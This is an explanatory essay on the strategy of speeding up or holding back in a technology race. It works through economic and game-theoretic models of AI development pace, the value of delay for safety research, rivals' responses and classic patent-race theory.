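# When a safety-focused developer should speed up or hold back in a technology race

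## The choice between speeding up and holding back

In a technology race, several projects develop the same technology and each expects to gain by finishing first. The projects may be companies, university laboratories or governments. In most races, a slow project loses only its own money or prestige. But some technologies, such as nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and advanced AI, can also hurt large numbers of people outside the projects who never agreed to the risk, so the speed of each project matters to everybody.

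A safety-focused developer is one that considers harm to everyone, not only its own profit, when it chooses how fast to move. It "speeds up" or "holds back" when it moves faster or slower than it would if it ignored its effect on rivals and on safety. Suppose such a developer is working on a dangerous technology and a less careful rival is a few months behind. Speeding up may keep the developer ahead and let it decide how the technology is first introduced to the world, but it leaves less time to find out what can go wrong, and the rival may move faster in response. Holding back gives the developer more time for safety work, but the rival may overtake it in those months.

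### What a project can speed up or delay

An AI company can speed up some of its activities while delaying others. These activities include doing research that makes its models more capable, starting training runs, using finished models inside the company, releasing models to the public, publishing methods, and doing safety work. People therefore learn very little from hearing that a company is "slowing down" unless they also know which activity is meant.

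Cutting the compute (chips, data centres and electricity) that a company gives to capability research, the work that makes models more powerful, slows progress less than proportionally. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models companies that each give half of their compute to this research. In the model, moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months. If a company halves its research share, this takes 22.1 months. The delay is small partly because half the compute yields more than half the progress. The stock of chips also doubles every six months whatever the company does, so six months after the cut the company has as much research compute as it had before.

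A developer can delay a training run even as the research around it speeds up. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, postponed the pretraining of its next model (the first stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports the delay alongside an estimate from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders also struggle to tell a real delay from an ordinary gap between runs. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished some pretraining and would have turned to later training stages anyway. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails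 in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes another restraint announced by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which delays one use of a finished model without changing when it is trained. On a trial basis, the company will wait 14 days before applying each new frontier model to research on the capabilities of later ones.

A developer can withhold a model from the public while using it internally, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Six weeks later, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It would offer the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Such a decision keeps a dangerous tool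 from the public but does not slow a company that uses the model in its own research. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports a debate at both companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

A gap between internal use and release also keeps rivals from seeing what the leader has. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that the longer new capabilities stay hidden before deployment, the harder it is for two firms to sustain mutual restraint, because either one could build a larger lead before the other could respond.

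The same discovery can give a developer reason to hold back publication and speed up protective work. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding their methods, and they now plan to move their own systems to unaffected encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

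Safety research can grow or stop during what headlines would call a pause in capability research, depending on where the freed compute goes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes a pause that gives all compute to customers from one that moves the capability research compute to safety research. Gan assumes that 50 percent of compute starts in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent with customers. With those shares, the first kind of pause ends safety research and the second raises it to 55 percent of compute.

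### Hazard, externality, best response and equilibrium

Hazard is the chance per unit of time of an event, such as a disaster or a discovery, given that it has not happened yet. A disaster hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. The probability of disaster in that year is slightly lower, about 11 percent (1 − e^−0.12), because a disaster can first occur in a later month only if the earlier months passed safely. Gan separates state hazard, the danger per month of having a technology at a given level, from step hazard, the danger of each advance to a new level. A pause in capability research stops step hazard, but state hazard continues, so the pause is worthwhile only if safety work during it makes up for the extra exposure.

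An externality is a cost that falls on others. Take three firms, each worth 100 unless a disaster ruins all of them. One firm can gain 2 by speeding up its capability research, which adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster. The expected loss to the three firms is 3, but the firm that speeds up bears only 1 of it, so it goes ahead and leaves the three worse off in total. If the disaster would also do 300 of damage to people outside the firms, the expected loss is 6, and a safety-focused developer counts all of it, while the firm still counts only 1. Most formal models leave out the harm to outsiders. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, disaster affects the firms only through lost profits, though they note that restraint would be easier to support if firms took any social losses into account.

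A best response is the choice that serves a project best, given what its rivals do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which each project's choice is a best response to the others. Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 100. If they go at the same speed, they split it evenly. If only one goes fast, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If there is a disaster, both get nothing. The table gives what a firm can expect to earn under three invented levels of danger.

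| Danger | Chance of disaster if neither, one or both go fast | Against a slow rival: go slow / go fast | Against a fast rival: go slow / go fast | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10%, 25%, 40% | 45 / 60 | 15 / 30 | Both fast |
| Middling | 10%, 50%, 70% | 45 / 40 | 10 / 15 | Both slow, or both fast |
| High | 10%, 70%, 90% | 45 / 24 | 6 / 5 | Both slow |

At low danger, going fast is the best response to either choice by the rival, so both firms go fast and earn 30 each, although they would earn 45 each if both went slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, the name that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to AI companies. At middling danger each firm does best by matching the other, and the outcome depends on what each expects. At high danger even a selfish firm goes slow. Fudenberg and Koh derive the same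 pattern in a much richer model, where two firms adjust their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate: racing alone at low hazard, either racing or pacing in between, pacing alone when hazard is high. (Pacing means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up with.)

Suppose one of the two firms is a safety-focused developer, and a disaster would do 1,000 of damage to outsiders. When the danger is low and the rival is fast, going slow costs the developer 15 in earnings but cuts the chance of disaster from 40 to 25 percent. That reduces outsiders' expected losses by 150, so the developer should hold back. But the 25 percent applies only if the danger is the same whichever firm is in front. If a careless rival alone in the lead would raise the chance of disaster to 45 percent, holding back increases outsiders' expected losses by 50. Much of the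 disagreement about racing is about how likely a disaster would be with such a rival alone in the lead.

### The four quantities on which the choice turns

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to think that a month of delay removes a lot of risk, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the AI systems at each level for safety research before stronger ones replace them. Gan measures the value of a month as the fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. At racing speed, the value is 8.3 percent a month in a scenario where full-speed development has a 75 percent probability of ending in catastrophe, and 1.7 percent if that probability is 25 percent. If the extra time produces no progress in safety research, the value is negative, because the delay only lengthens exposure to state hazard.

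The choice also depends on how rivals respond to a slowdown. They may slow too, carry on as before, or speed up to exploit the opening. In Gan's model of three companies, when one cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute. They don't respond to a small cut, but if the commercial prize were smaller, they would respond to one by speeding up. People may behave differently from profit-maximising firms in a model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants based their choices on their opponent's last move and their own position, and that those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. If companies behave that way, a leader that pulls further ahead may make its followers less careful.

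The choice also depends on the value of being first. A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain from entering before others rather than from having a better product. When it is large, it gives a company reason for preemption, which means acting earlier than it otherwise would so that a rival does not act first. Gan assumes that a one-year head start over two evenly matched rivals raises a company's chance of winning the commercial prize from one third to 55 percent. A safety-focused developer may also value being first for other reasons, such as influence over industry practice, and it can lose these benefits along with the revenue if a rival is first.

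The last quantity is how long a lead lasts. A lead is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present position if the leader stopped. The two often differ. A follower six months behind that works at half the leader's pace needs twelve months to catch up, while one that can copy published methods, hire the leader's staff, steal its files or train on its outputs might need three. This spread of knowledge is called diffusion. Leads in AI are short. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the American frontier companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months. A six-week delay would use up half of a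 three-month lead.

Gan fits three of the four quantities into a single inequality. With N companies, a discount rate of r a month, a prize that makes up a share π of what the industry stands to gain, and a number κ for how strongly earlier arrival improves the odds of winning it, a profit-seeking company accepts one more month of delay only if

value of a month ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

For three companies, with r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the threshold on the right-hand side is about 8.3 percent a month. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points, the externality for 0.5, and the contest for the prize for the remaining 7.5. Under a common rule, a limit on speed that binds every developer, the threshold drops to 0.25 percent, because nobody gains or loses ground by waiting and each month of delay lowers the hazard from all the companies together. Gan chose κ so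 that the companies in the model would put half of their compute into capability research, so the 7.5 is how strong the contest must be for companies to race that hard, not a measurement. The length of a lead does not appear in the threshold because Gan's companies start level.

### The main positions

One position is that a safety-focused developer should try to lead the race and be careful while leading. Amodei defends a version in which a leading company publishes its safety methods and competes for staff by having good practices, so that other companies copy both. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, and he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy draws other companies into the race for superintelligence as well as the race for safety.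 He also argues that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place.

Others think a developer should hold back whatever its rivals do. This makes sense if a month of delay removes more risk than falling behind adds, or if rivals fear a disaster enough to slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives this view some support, because a firm in it can pause on its own and still benefit from its rival's wish to avoid catastrophe.

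Some people would hold back only under a common rule, because they think one developer's restraint achieves too little to justify the sacrifice. In Gan's scenario, one company's restraint reduces risk 27 percent as much as the same restraint would if it bound all three companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed anywhere in a jurisdiction, so its definition includes a common rule.

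Mills reports that some people inside the leading companies want all training of new models to stop, because they doubt that anyone will find a way to control the most advanced ones. Amodei calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The opposite view is that a developer should go fast, because delay leads to deaths that could have been prevented or lets others take the lead. Fudenberg and Koh name Andreessen, Aschenbrenner and Cowen among the writers who have argued that if one firm slows down, a rival will press ahead. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser similarly argues, and Anthropic and OpenAI agree, that slowing legitimate research on codes will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease for which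 a cure arrived only a few years later. He considers such deaths and the danger of leaving AI to authoritarian states, but still concludes that companies must improve their models more slowly.

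## What delay buys when there is no rival

Nobody can overtake a developer with no competitors, so all it loses by waiting is the benefit of having the technology sooner. But it still can't assume that slower is safer. Extra time lets it learn how to make the technology safe, but also prolongs people's exposure to a version that is already dangerous.

### State hazard and step hazard

A stockpile of nuclear weapons is a state hazard, which means it is dangerous for as long as it exists. An accident or a false alarm could start a war in any month. The first test of a new kind of bomb is a step hazard, because nobody knows exactly what the bomb will do, but that danger is over once the test has gone safely. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the distinction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* uses the term "transition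 risk" for a step hazard.

If a developer takes twice as long to make the same advances, people spend twice as long at each dangerous level, and the steps between levels are as risky as before. On this reckoning delay only adds danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the same reasoning to argue for faster technological progress in general. They write δ(A) for the hazard, at technology level A, of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Cumulative hazard is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

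cumulative hazard = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (speed at A) dA

If the hazard never falls towards zero at high levels of technology, this sum is infinite and disaster is certain at any speed. If the hazard does eventually fall, moving faster gets people through the dangerous levels sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect it to fall. As people grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. In their illustration, the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. A ten-year leap forward raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

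If step hazard per month is proportional to the speed of progress, the total step hazard is the same at any speed. If running two risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after the other, going faster raises the total. Stopping for ever avoids all the later steps, but people then go on living with the existing state hazard.

The newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) finds that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is an argument against stopping permanently, but the present rate could still be well above the safest one. 2PM, a business blog, is therefore wrong to infer from this finding, in *Strategy* (2026), that slowing down usually makes disaster more likely.

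The argument is also about speeding up every technology together, including the protective ones, whereas an AI developer speeds up only one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this difference is decisive. Suppose danger rises in proportion to the level of technology, while safety measures improve only with time and shrink the hazard by a factor of (1 + t)². If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative hazard is finite and people may survive. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative hazard is infinite and they will not. So for a single developer, the value of delay depends greatly on whether safety knowledge comes with time or with capability.

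### A model of one developer's takeoff

Gan's takeoff model, the source of several figures in the previous section, quantifies this trade-off. In the model, four quantities change over the same 18 months of full-speed development, which run from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that is better than human scientists in every field.

Compute doubles every six months, as before.

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the last. It grows at a rate equal to the current model's research productivity multiplied by the square root of the compute used for capability research. With the same compute, the final model does research ten times as fast as the first. Compute also grows, so research speeds up 28-fold over the period, and capability passes the halfway mark only after about 15 months.

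Safety knowledge, S, grows by 0.086 a month when safety research gets its usual 5 percent of compute. Half of this growth comes from studying the developer's deployed models and needs no dedicated compute. The other half rises with the square root of safety research's share of compute. Giving safety research all the compute therefore makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast.

Hazard combines the other quantities:

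hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

The last factor is the protection that knowledge provides. A year of safety research at the usual share adds 12 × 0.086 = 1.03 to S, which reduces the hazard at every later level to e^(−1.03), or about 36 percent, of what it would have been. Eight months of research halve the hazard. Gan assumes that what researchers learn from weak models protects equally well against much stronger ones. If the early lessons stop applying, an early delay reduces the later hazard by less.

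At full speed, the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 at the start of the takeoff to 1.20 at the end, even with the knowledge that accumulates along the way. If the hazard stayed at that final level for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be about 70 percent. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months.

These are figures for a scenario, and they differ in where they come from.

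| Origin | Figures |
|---|---|
| Judgements in the AI Futures Project's worked example | 18 months at full speed; a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed; 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it |
| Gan's assumptions | Growth of compute; the square-root and tenfold rules for research speed; half of the hazard is state hazard; three quarters of it falls in the upper half of the capability range; the 40% case is equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start; danger ends at the last milestone |
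| Fitted to the judgements | Growth of safety knowledge at 0.086 a month; the overall scale of the hazard; the overall scale of research speed |
| Results | The path of the hazard over time; the value of a month of delay; the date at which that value turns negative |

Gan chose 0.086 so that a year's pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, so the 36 percent figure is not independent evidence that delay works. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives the arithmetic. A 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. The year of learning multiplies this by 0.356, which leaves 0.493. Waiting for a year beside the first model adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 corresponds to a probability of 40 percent. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Amodei argues that today's models make such research far more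 productive than it was a few years ago, but this does not establish a rate.

### The value of a month

For a short halt in capability research, after which the developer carries on exactly as it would have done, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* derives a simple formula for the value of a month (the fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay):

value of a month = (knowledge gained in a month × hazard still ahead) − state hazard during the month

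At the start of the takeoff, this comes to 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. The gain is large because nearly all the danger lies ahead and the current model is fairly safe. (The 8.3 percent a month in the previous section is slightly different because it measures the effect of putting a little less compute into capability research throughout the period.) As a rule of thumb from the same formula, when knowledge grows by 0.086 a month, a halt lowers risk if the hazard still ahead is more than about twelve times the current monthly state hazard.

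If safety research achieves nothing, the first term is zero and the value is negative. In that case, no developer in Gan's model would slow down, with or without rivals.

The value of delay can be negative even while safety knowledge is growing. Suppose the state hazard is the same at every technology level and moving from one level to the next carries no danger. A one-month delay then postpones nothing worse than what people already face, and it adds a month of exposure at the end of the period with nothing to offset it.

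In Gan's main scenario, the value of a halt turns negative after month 15.9, because by then the current model is very dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. This result depends heavily on the assumption that danger ends at the last milestone, perhaps because an AI that surpasses human experts and is still under control can help make its successors safe. If the danger continued past that milestone, more hazard would lie ahead at month 16, and a late halt would be worth more.

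### What waiting costs

A developer without rivals should weigh the lower risk that delay brings against the good the technology would have done in the meantime. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the answer depends heavily on how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer.

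How long people should keep running a risky AI depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as they grow richer. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year with a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. Running the AI for another year permanently adds 10 percent to consumption and puts 1 percent of the value of life at risk, which is worthwhile only while a year of life is worth less than ten times yearly consumption. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, a year of life reaches that value after 40 years. By then people consume 55 times as much and have run a 33 percent risk of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, compared with 1 for the logarithm), they should stop after four and a half years,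 having run a risk of about 4 percent.

*AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes one exception Jones makes to this caution. If AI could also help people live longer, they might accept much more risk, because the benefit would then be of the same kind as the loss. Jones's model is less useful for deciding how long to delay, because in the model waiting doesn't make the AI any safer. The risk comes from running the AI, and the total risk is the same no matter when people start running it.

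Bostrom bases his whole argument on longer lives. He compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching at once raises their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any risk below 97 percent.

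That figure compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets safety work reduce the risk over time, the best choice is often to wait, usually for a few years at most. The best wait is longer when safety progress is moderate than when it is very slow or very fast. For example, assume his two lifespans and a 50 percent risk that a launch today would kill everyone. If safety work removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, waiting achieves so little that existing people do best to launch at once. At 10 percent a year, they should wait a little over nine years. At 50 percent a year, they should wait about four, because most of the risk has gone by then.

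Bostrom finds that discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens the best delay, and that a better quality of life after the launch shortens it. For many settings he recommends moving quickly to a capable system and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

An obvious objection is that life expectancy is an average. By this measure, a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years, with immediate death otherwise, is slightly better than a certain 40 years, but few people would take that trade for themselves, let alone impose it on everyone else. Future generations matter too. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he had planned a second analysis of how to minimise existential risk but left it for later work. In 2003 he argued that, if future generations count, even very long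 delays can be worthwhile when they lower that risk.

A commenter on the forum post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expects people to quote the paper as support for acceleration, even though its calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the narrow viewpoint as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. That reading fits the paper's tone, but in its model waiting is the better choice when the risk is high and safety work is making steady progress.

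The harm Bostrom attributes to delay is small beside the benefit in Gan's scenario. About 170,000 people die every day, so even if AI would have prevented every death, a month's delay would lose about 5 million lives, or 0.06 percent of the people alive. A month's halt at the start of Gan's takeoff lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 2.9 percentage points, which is more than forty times as much. If safety research were only a twenty-fifth as productive as Gan supposes, and the 75 percent risk were unchanged, the benefit of the first month of delay would still roughly equal the harm. The comparison leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for waiting, and other dangers that AI might remove, such as pandemics, which would weaken it.

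### Adopting slowly in order to learn

In the calculations so far, the size of the danger is known. When it is unknown, a slow start can be valuable because early use can show how dangerous the technology is. Suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe, in which case it is worth 1 a year for 20 years. If it is dangerous, adopting it everywhere does irreversible damage of 60. Immediate adoption has an expected value of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60, which is 4. Now suppose a tenth of the economy tries it for two years, which is long enough to find out whether it is safe. The trial gives up most of two years' benefits but limits the possible damage to 6, and the expected value rises to 13.4.

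The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) analyse this problem for technologies that transform the whole economy. Gan (2026) writes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that adoption in their model is gradual when society learns about the risks over time. Less intuitively, they also find that if a disaster would do great damage, faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's productivity, so people have more to lose by the time a fast-improving technology turns out to be harmful.

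Gan contrasts this with work by another economist, Joshua Gans, in which people learn about the harms only by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption. A developer therefore has to ask how it will learn about dangers. Laboratory tests can find some faults before release, but others appear only after many people have used the product. The developer learns more about those from a small early release than from a long wait. This is a reason to release slowly, but much less of a reason to slow research, unless the research itself is dangerous.

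### Choosing which work to hasten

A developer also chooses which kinds of work to speed up. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle of delaying dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten human survival, and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022, looking for technologies that make a risky technology safer, defend people against it or replace it. For example, a government worried about engineered viruses could hasten vaccines and early detection while discouraging research that makes viruses more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this approach may well lower the risk of a catastrophic pandemic more than speeding up or slowing down all research would.

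For an AI developer, much of the choice is about how to allocate compute. Gan compares two sources of compute for more safety research. The developer can take it from capability research, which delays every later model, or from customers, which delays none. In the main scenario, customers give up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff, and safety research gets most of the extra compute early, when most of the danger its findings can reduce is still ahead. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any model. If the starting risk is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Allowing the developer to slow capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point for the same loss of services to customers.

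If safety research is anywhere near as productive as Gan supposes, a developer without rivals could remove a good part of the risk without slowing capability research. Larger reductions do require slowing it, because each further cut in services hurts customers more than the last. Slowing down also hurts customers less than cutting services if they would gain little from the chips that capability research frees at the end of the takeoff.

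All this depends on being able to tell safety research from capability research. A method for understanding what happens inside a model may also help engineers build a stronger one. A company can then move compute into work it describes as safety research and find its models improving faster than before. Gan finds that a regulator loses more by fixing the shares of compute in advance when there are such spillovers, because the regulator doesn't yet know how much capability a given amount of safety work will add.

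## How rivals respond when one project changes speed

A developer with rivals has to guess how they will react when it changes speed. Around 1980, economists began to study this problem with models of patent races. In these models, several firms spend money on the same invention, the discovery comes at a random time, and the first firm to make it takes the whole prize. Fudenberg and Koh point out that research in the classic models creates no shared risk of disaster. The rivals care about the prize and their costs, and they ignore safety.

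### The odds of winning and the date of discovery

Suppose a safety-focused developer and a careless rival each have a hazard of success of 0.1 a year. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) gives formulas for this kind of race. A project's chance of being first is its own hazard divided by the sum of all the projects' hazards, and the expected wait until one succeeds is one divided by that sum. So each project has an even chance of winning, and the expected wait is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 years.

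Now suppose the developer speeds up its research and doubles its hazard to 0.2. If the rival's hazard stays at 0.1, the developer's chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 2/3 (0.2 ÷ 0.3), and the expected wait falls to 3 years 4 months. If the rival then doubles its hazard too, the developer's chance returns to 1/2 and the expected wait falls to 2 years 6 months.

Whether the developer should double its speed depends on how much safer the technology would have become in the lost time. Suppose the technology has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if the developer gets it first and a 40 percent chance if the rival does. With even odds, the overall risk is 25 percent. If the developer doubles its speed and the rival doesn't respond, the risk falls to 20 percent, but the technology arrives 20 months sooner. If safety research in those 20 months would have cut the risk by more than five percentage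 points, the developer has made a disaster more likely. If the rival also doubles its speed, the developer gains nothing and both lose 30 months of safety research.

### Paying once, or paying until someone wins

How much a selfish rival will respond depends on how it pays for research. Let h be the hazard that a firm chooses for itself, a the sum of its rivals' hazards, V the value of the prize on the day of discovery, and r the yearly rate at which the firm discounts future money. The probability that nobody has succeeded by time t is e^(−(a + h)t). The firm's expected winnings, discounted to the present, are therefore

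∫ hV e^(−(a + h + r)t) dt = hV ÷ (a + h + r).

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumes that each firm pays for all its research at the start. If a hazard of h costs c(h), the firm maximises hV ÷ (a + h + r) − c(h). It does best to raise h until a little more would add as much to its costs as to its winnings:

V(a + r) ÷ (a + h + r)² = c′(h)

When a rival speeds up, a rises. The left-hand side then falls if h is less than a + r, and rises if h is greater. Between two equal firms, h equals a, which is less than a + r, so the left-hand side falls and the firm does best to spend less. Its rival is now more likely to take the prize before the firm's extra spending pays off.

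A firm that is much faster than its rivals instead speeds up when the developer does. Before the developer sped up, the firm faced little competition, so it had little reason to put in extra effort. This happens, for example, when the firm's hazard rate (its chance of finishing per unit of time) is 0.3, the developer's is 0.1, and the discount rate is 5 percent.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, change the way firms pay. Each firm now spends c(h) a year until somebody makes the discovery, and then everyone stops. Leaving out any fixed cost of entry, the firm's expected profit is

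W = (hV − c(h)) ÷ (a + h + r),

and its best choice of h satisfies

c′(h) = V − W.

A firm that works slightly faster is slightly more likely to win today. Winning brings in V but ends a race worth W to the firm, so the gain is V − W. A faster rival lowers W, which raises the gain from winning now, so the firm speeds up. The race will probably be shorter too, so the firm expects to keep up the extra effort for less time.

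A numerical example shows how large these responses are. The prize is 100, the discount rate is 5 percent, and the cost rises with the square of the hazard. In each model, the cost is set so that two equal firms both choose a hazard of 0.1. The developer then doubles its hazard for reasons of its own.

| Rival's response | Rival's new hazard | Developer's chance of winning | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
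| None | 0.100 | 67% | 3 years 4 months |
| Best response if it pays at the start | 0.090 | 69% | 3 years 5 months |
| Best response if it pays until someone wins | 0.109 | 65% | 3 years 3 months |
| Matches the developer | 0.200 | 50% | 2 years 6 months |

The rival speeds up in one model and slows down in the other, but in both its speed changes by only about a tenth. The developer's own decision has a much larger effect on when the discovery comes. With these costs, a rival that pays as it goes would match the developer only if it thought the prize was worth 210 instead of 100. A rival that pays at the start would have to value it at 389. That is possible, since a sudden rush by a well-informed developer might persuade others that the prize is larger than they had thought.

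If the developer holds back and halves its hazard, both responses reverse. A rival that pays at the start speeds up slightly, to a hazard of 0.102, while one that pays as it goes slows to 0.091.

Even when the rival speeds up, it may not spend more in total. In the example, the rival that pays as it goes raises its yearly spending from 3.75 to about 4.5, but its expected total spending falls from 18.75 to 14.5 because the race is shorter.

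Vickers finds it hard to choose between the two models, and most real projects mix the two. An AI company pays for data centres well in advance but pays salaries and electricity bills as it goes. When Vickers combines the two kinds of cost, additional rivals could raise or lower a firm's spending.

The order in which firms commit their money also matters. In Loury's model, firms all invest at once and cannot take their money back, so a firm that speeds up afterwards has no effect on what its rivals invest. To discourage them, it has to make its intentions known before they commit. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) considers firms that invest one after another and can see at certain points how much has been invested so far. Early firms then influence how much later ones invest.

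Adding firms brings the first discovery forward in both models. With the number of firms fixed, each invests more than would be best for all of them together, because it ignores the losses it causes the others. *Distributional Competition* (2026) reaches a similar result without assuming a constant hazard. In its model, each firm can choose, at a cost, any probability distribution of breakthrough dates, and competition still brings breakthroughs at least as early as a planner would want. Rivalry can therefore make research too fast even when the technology is harmless. Loury's version leaves out benefits to the public, though, and those might justify some of the speed.

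### When a small lead ends the race

In the models discussed so far, no firm can be ahead of another. A firm's chance of success at any moment depends only on its current spending, so a firm that has worked for ten years without success is no closer to it than a new firm spending the same amount. Vickers remarks that, strictly speaking, these are not models of races.

They also treat each firm's luck as independent. If all the firms face the same unknown obstacles, a follower has little chance of making the discovery until it has passed the leader. AI companies that train similar models by similar methods are probably closer to this case, which makes their position in the race more important.

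*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race in which a firm's chance of making the discovery at any given moment rises with its experience. Each of two firms either works at a fixed pace or quits for good. One firm alone would expect a profit, but if both kept going until the discovery, both would expect a loss. Under these conditions, if one firm starts even a day before the other, the later firm quits immediately.

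The argument works backwards from the point where the leader has gained enough experience to expect to break even against a rival that never quits. From then on, the leader will stay in whatever happens. The follower has not reached that point, so it would have to quit to avoid a loss. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits at the start, even though it might have won by luck, rather than pay for a race it would later abandon.

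A safety-focused developer that wants to lead does best when a tiny head start is enough to make its rival drop out, because it can then work at whatever pace it likes. But this depends on the rival having no way to get ahead.

A follower can overtake the leader if the research has stages. Suppose the firms must first make a preliminary invention and then turn it into something they can patent. The less experienced firm may still make the preliminary invention first, and its rival may then have to quit. Fudenberg and colleagues call this leapfrogging. Depending on the costs and the size of the lead, the follower may quit at the start, work until a certain date and then quit, or stay in unless the leader makes the preliminary invention early enough.

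Secrecy can also keep a follower in the race. In another model, research progress doesn't depend on luck. A firm can take one step in each period, or two steps at more than twice the cost, and it learns what its rival has done only after the period ends. A follower that is two or more steps behind quits, and the leader continues at one step per period. A follower only one step behind can stay in the race because it might draw level before the leader notices.

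For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, and in each period a firm can take one step at a cost of 8 or sprint two steps at a cost of 20. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has done more work wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. If the leader always took one step, the follower would sprint and tie, but if the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit and the extra cost of sprinting would be wasted. In equilibrium, both firms therefore randomize, with the leader sprinting 60 percent of the time and the follower quitting 76 percent of the time. The follower wins only about 5 percent of these races, but the risk of losing makes the leader sprint in most of them, usually against a follower that has quit.

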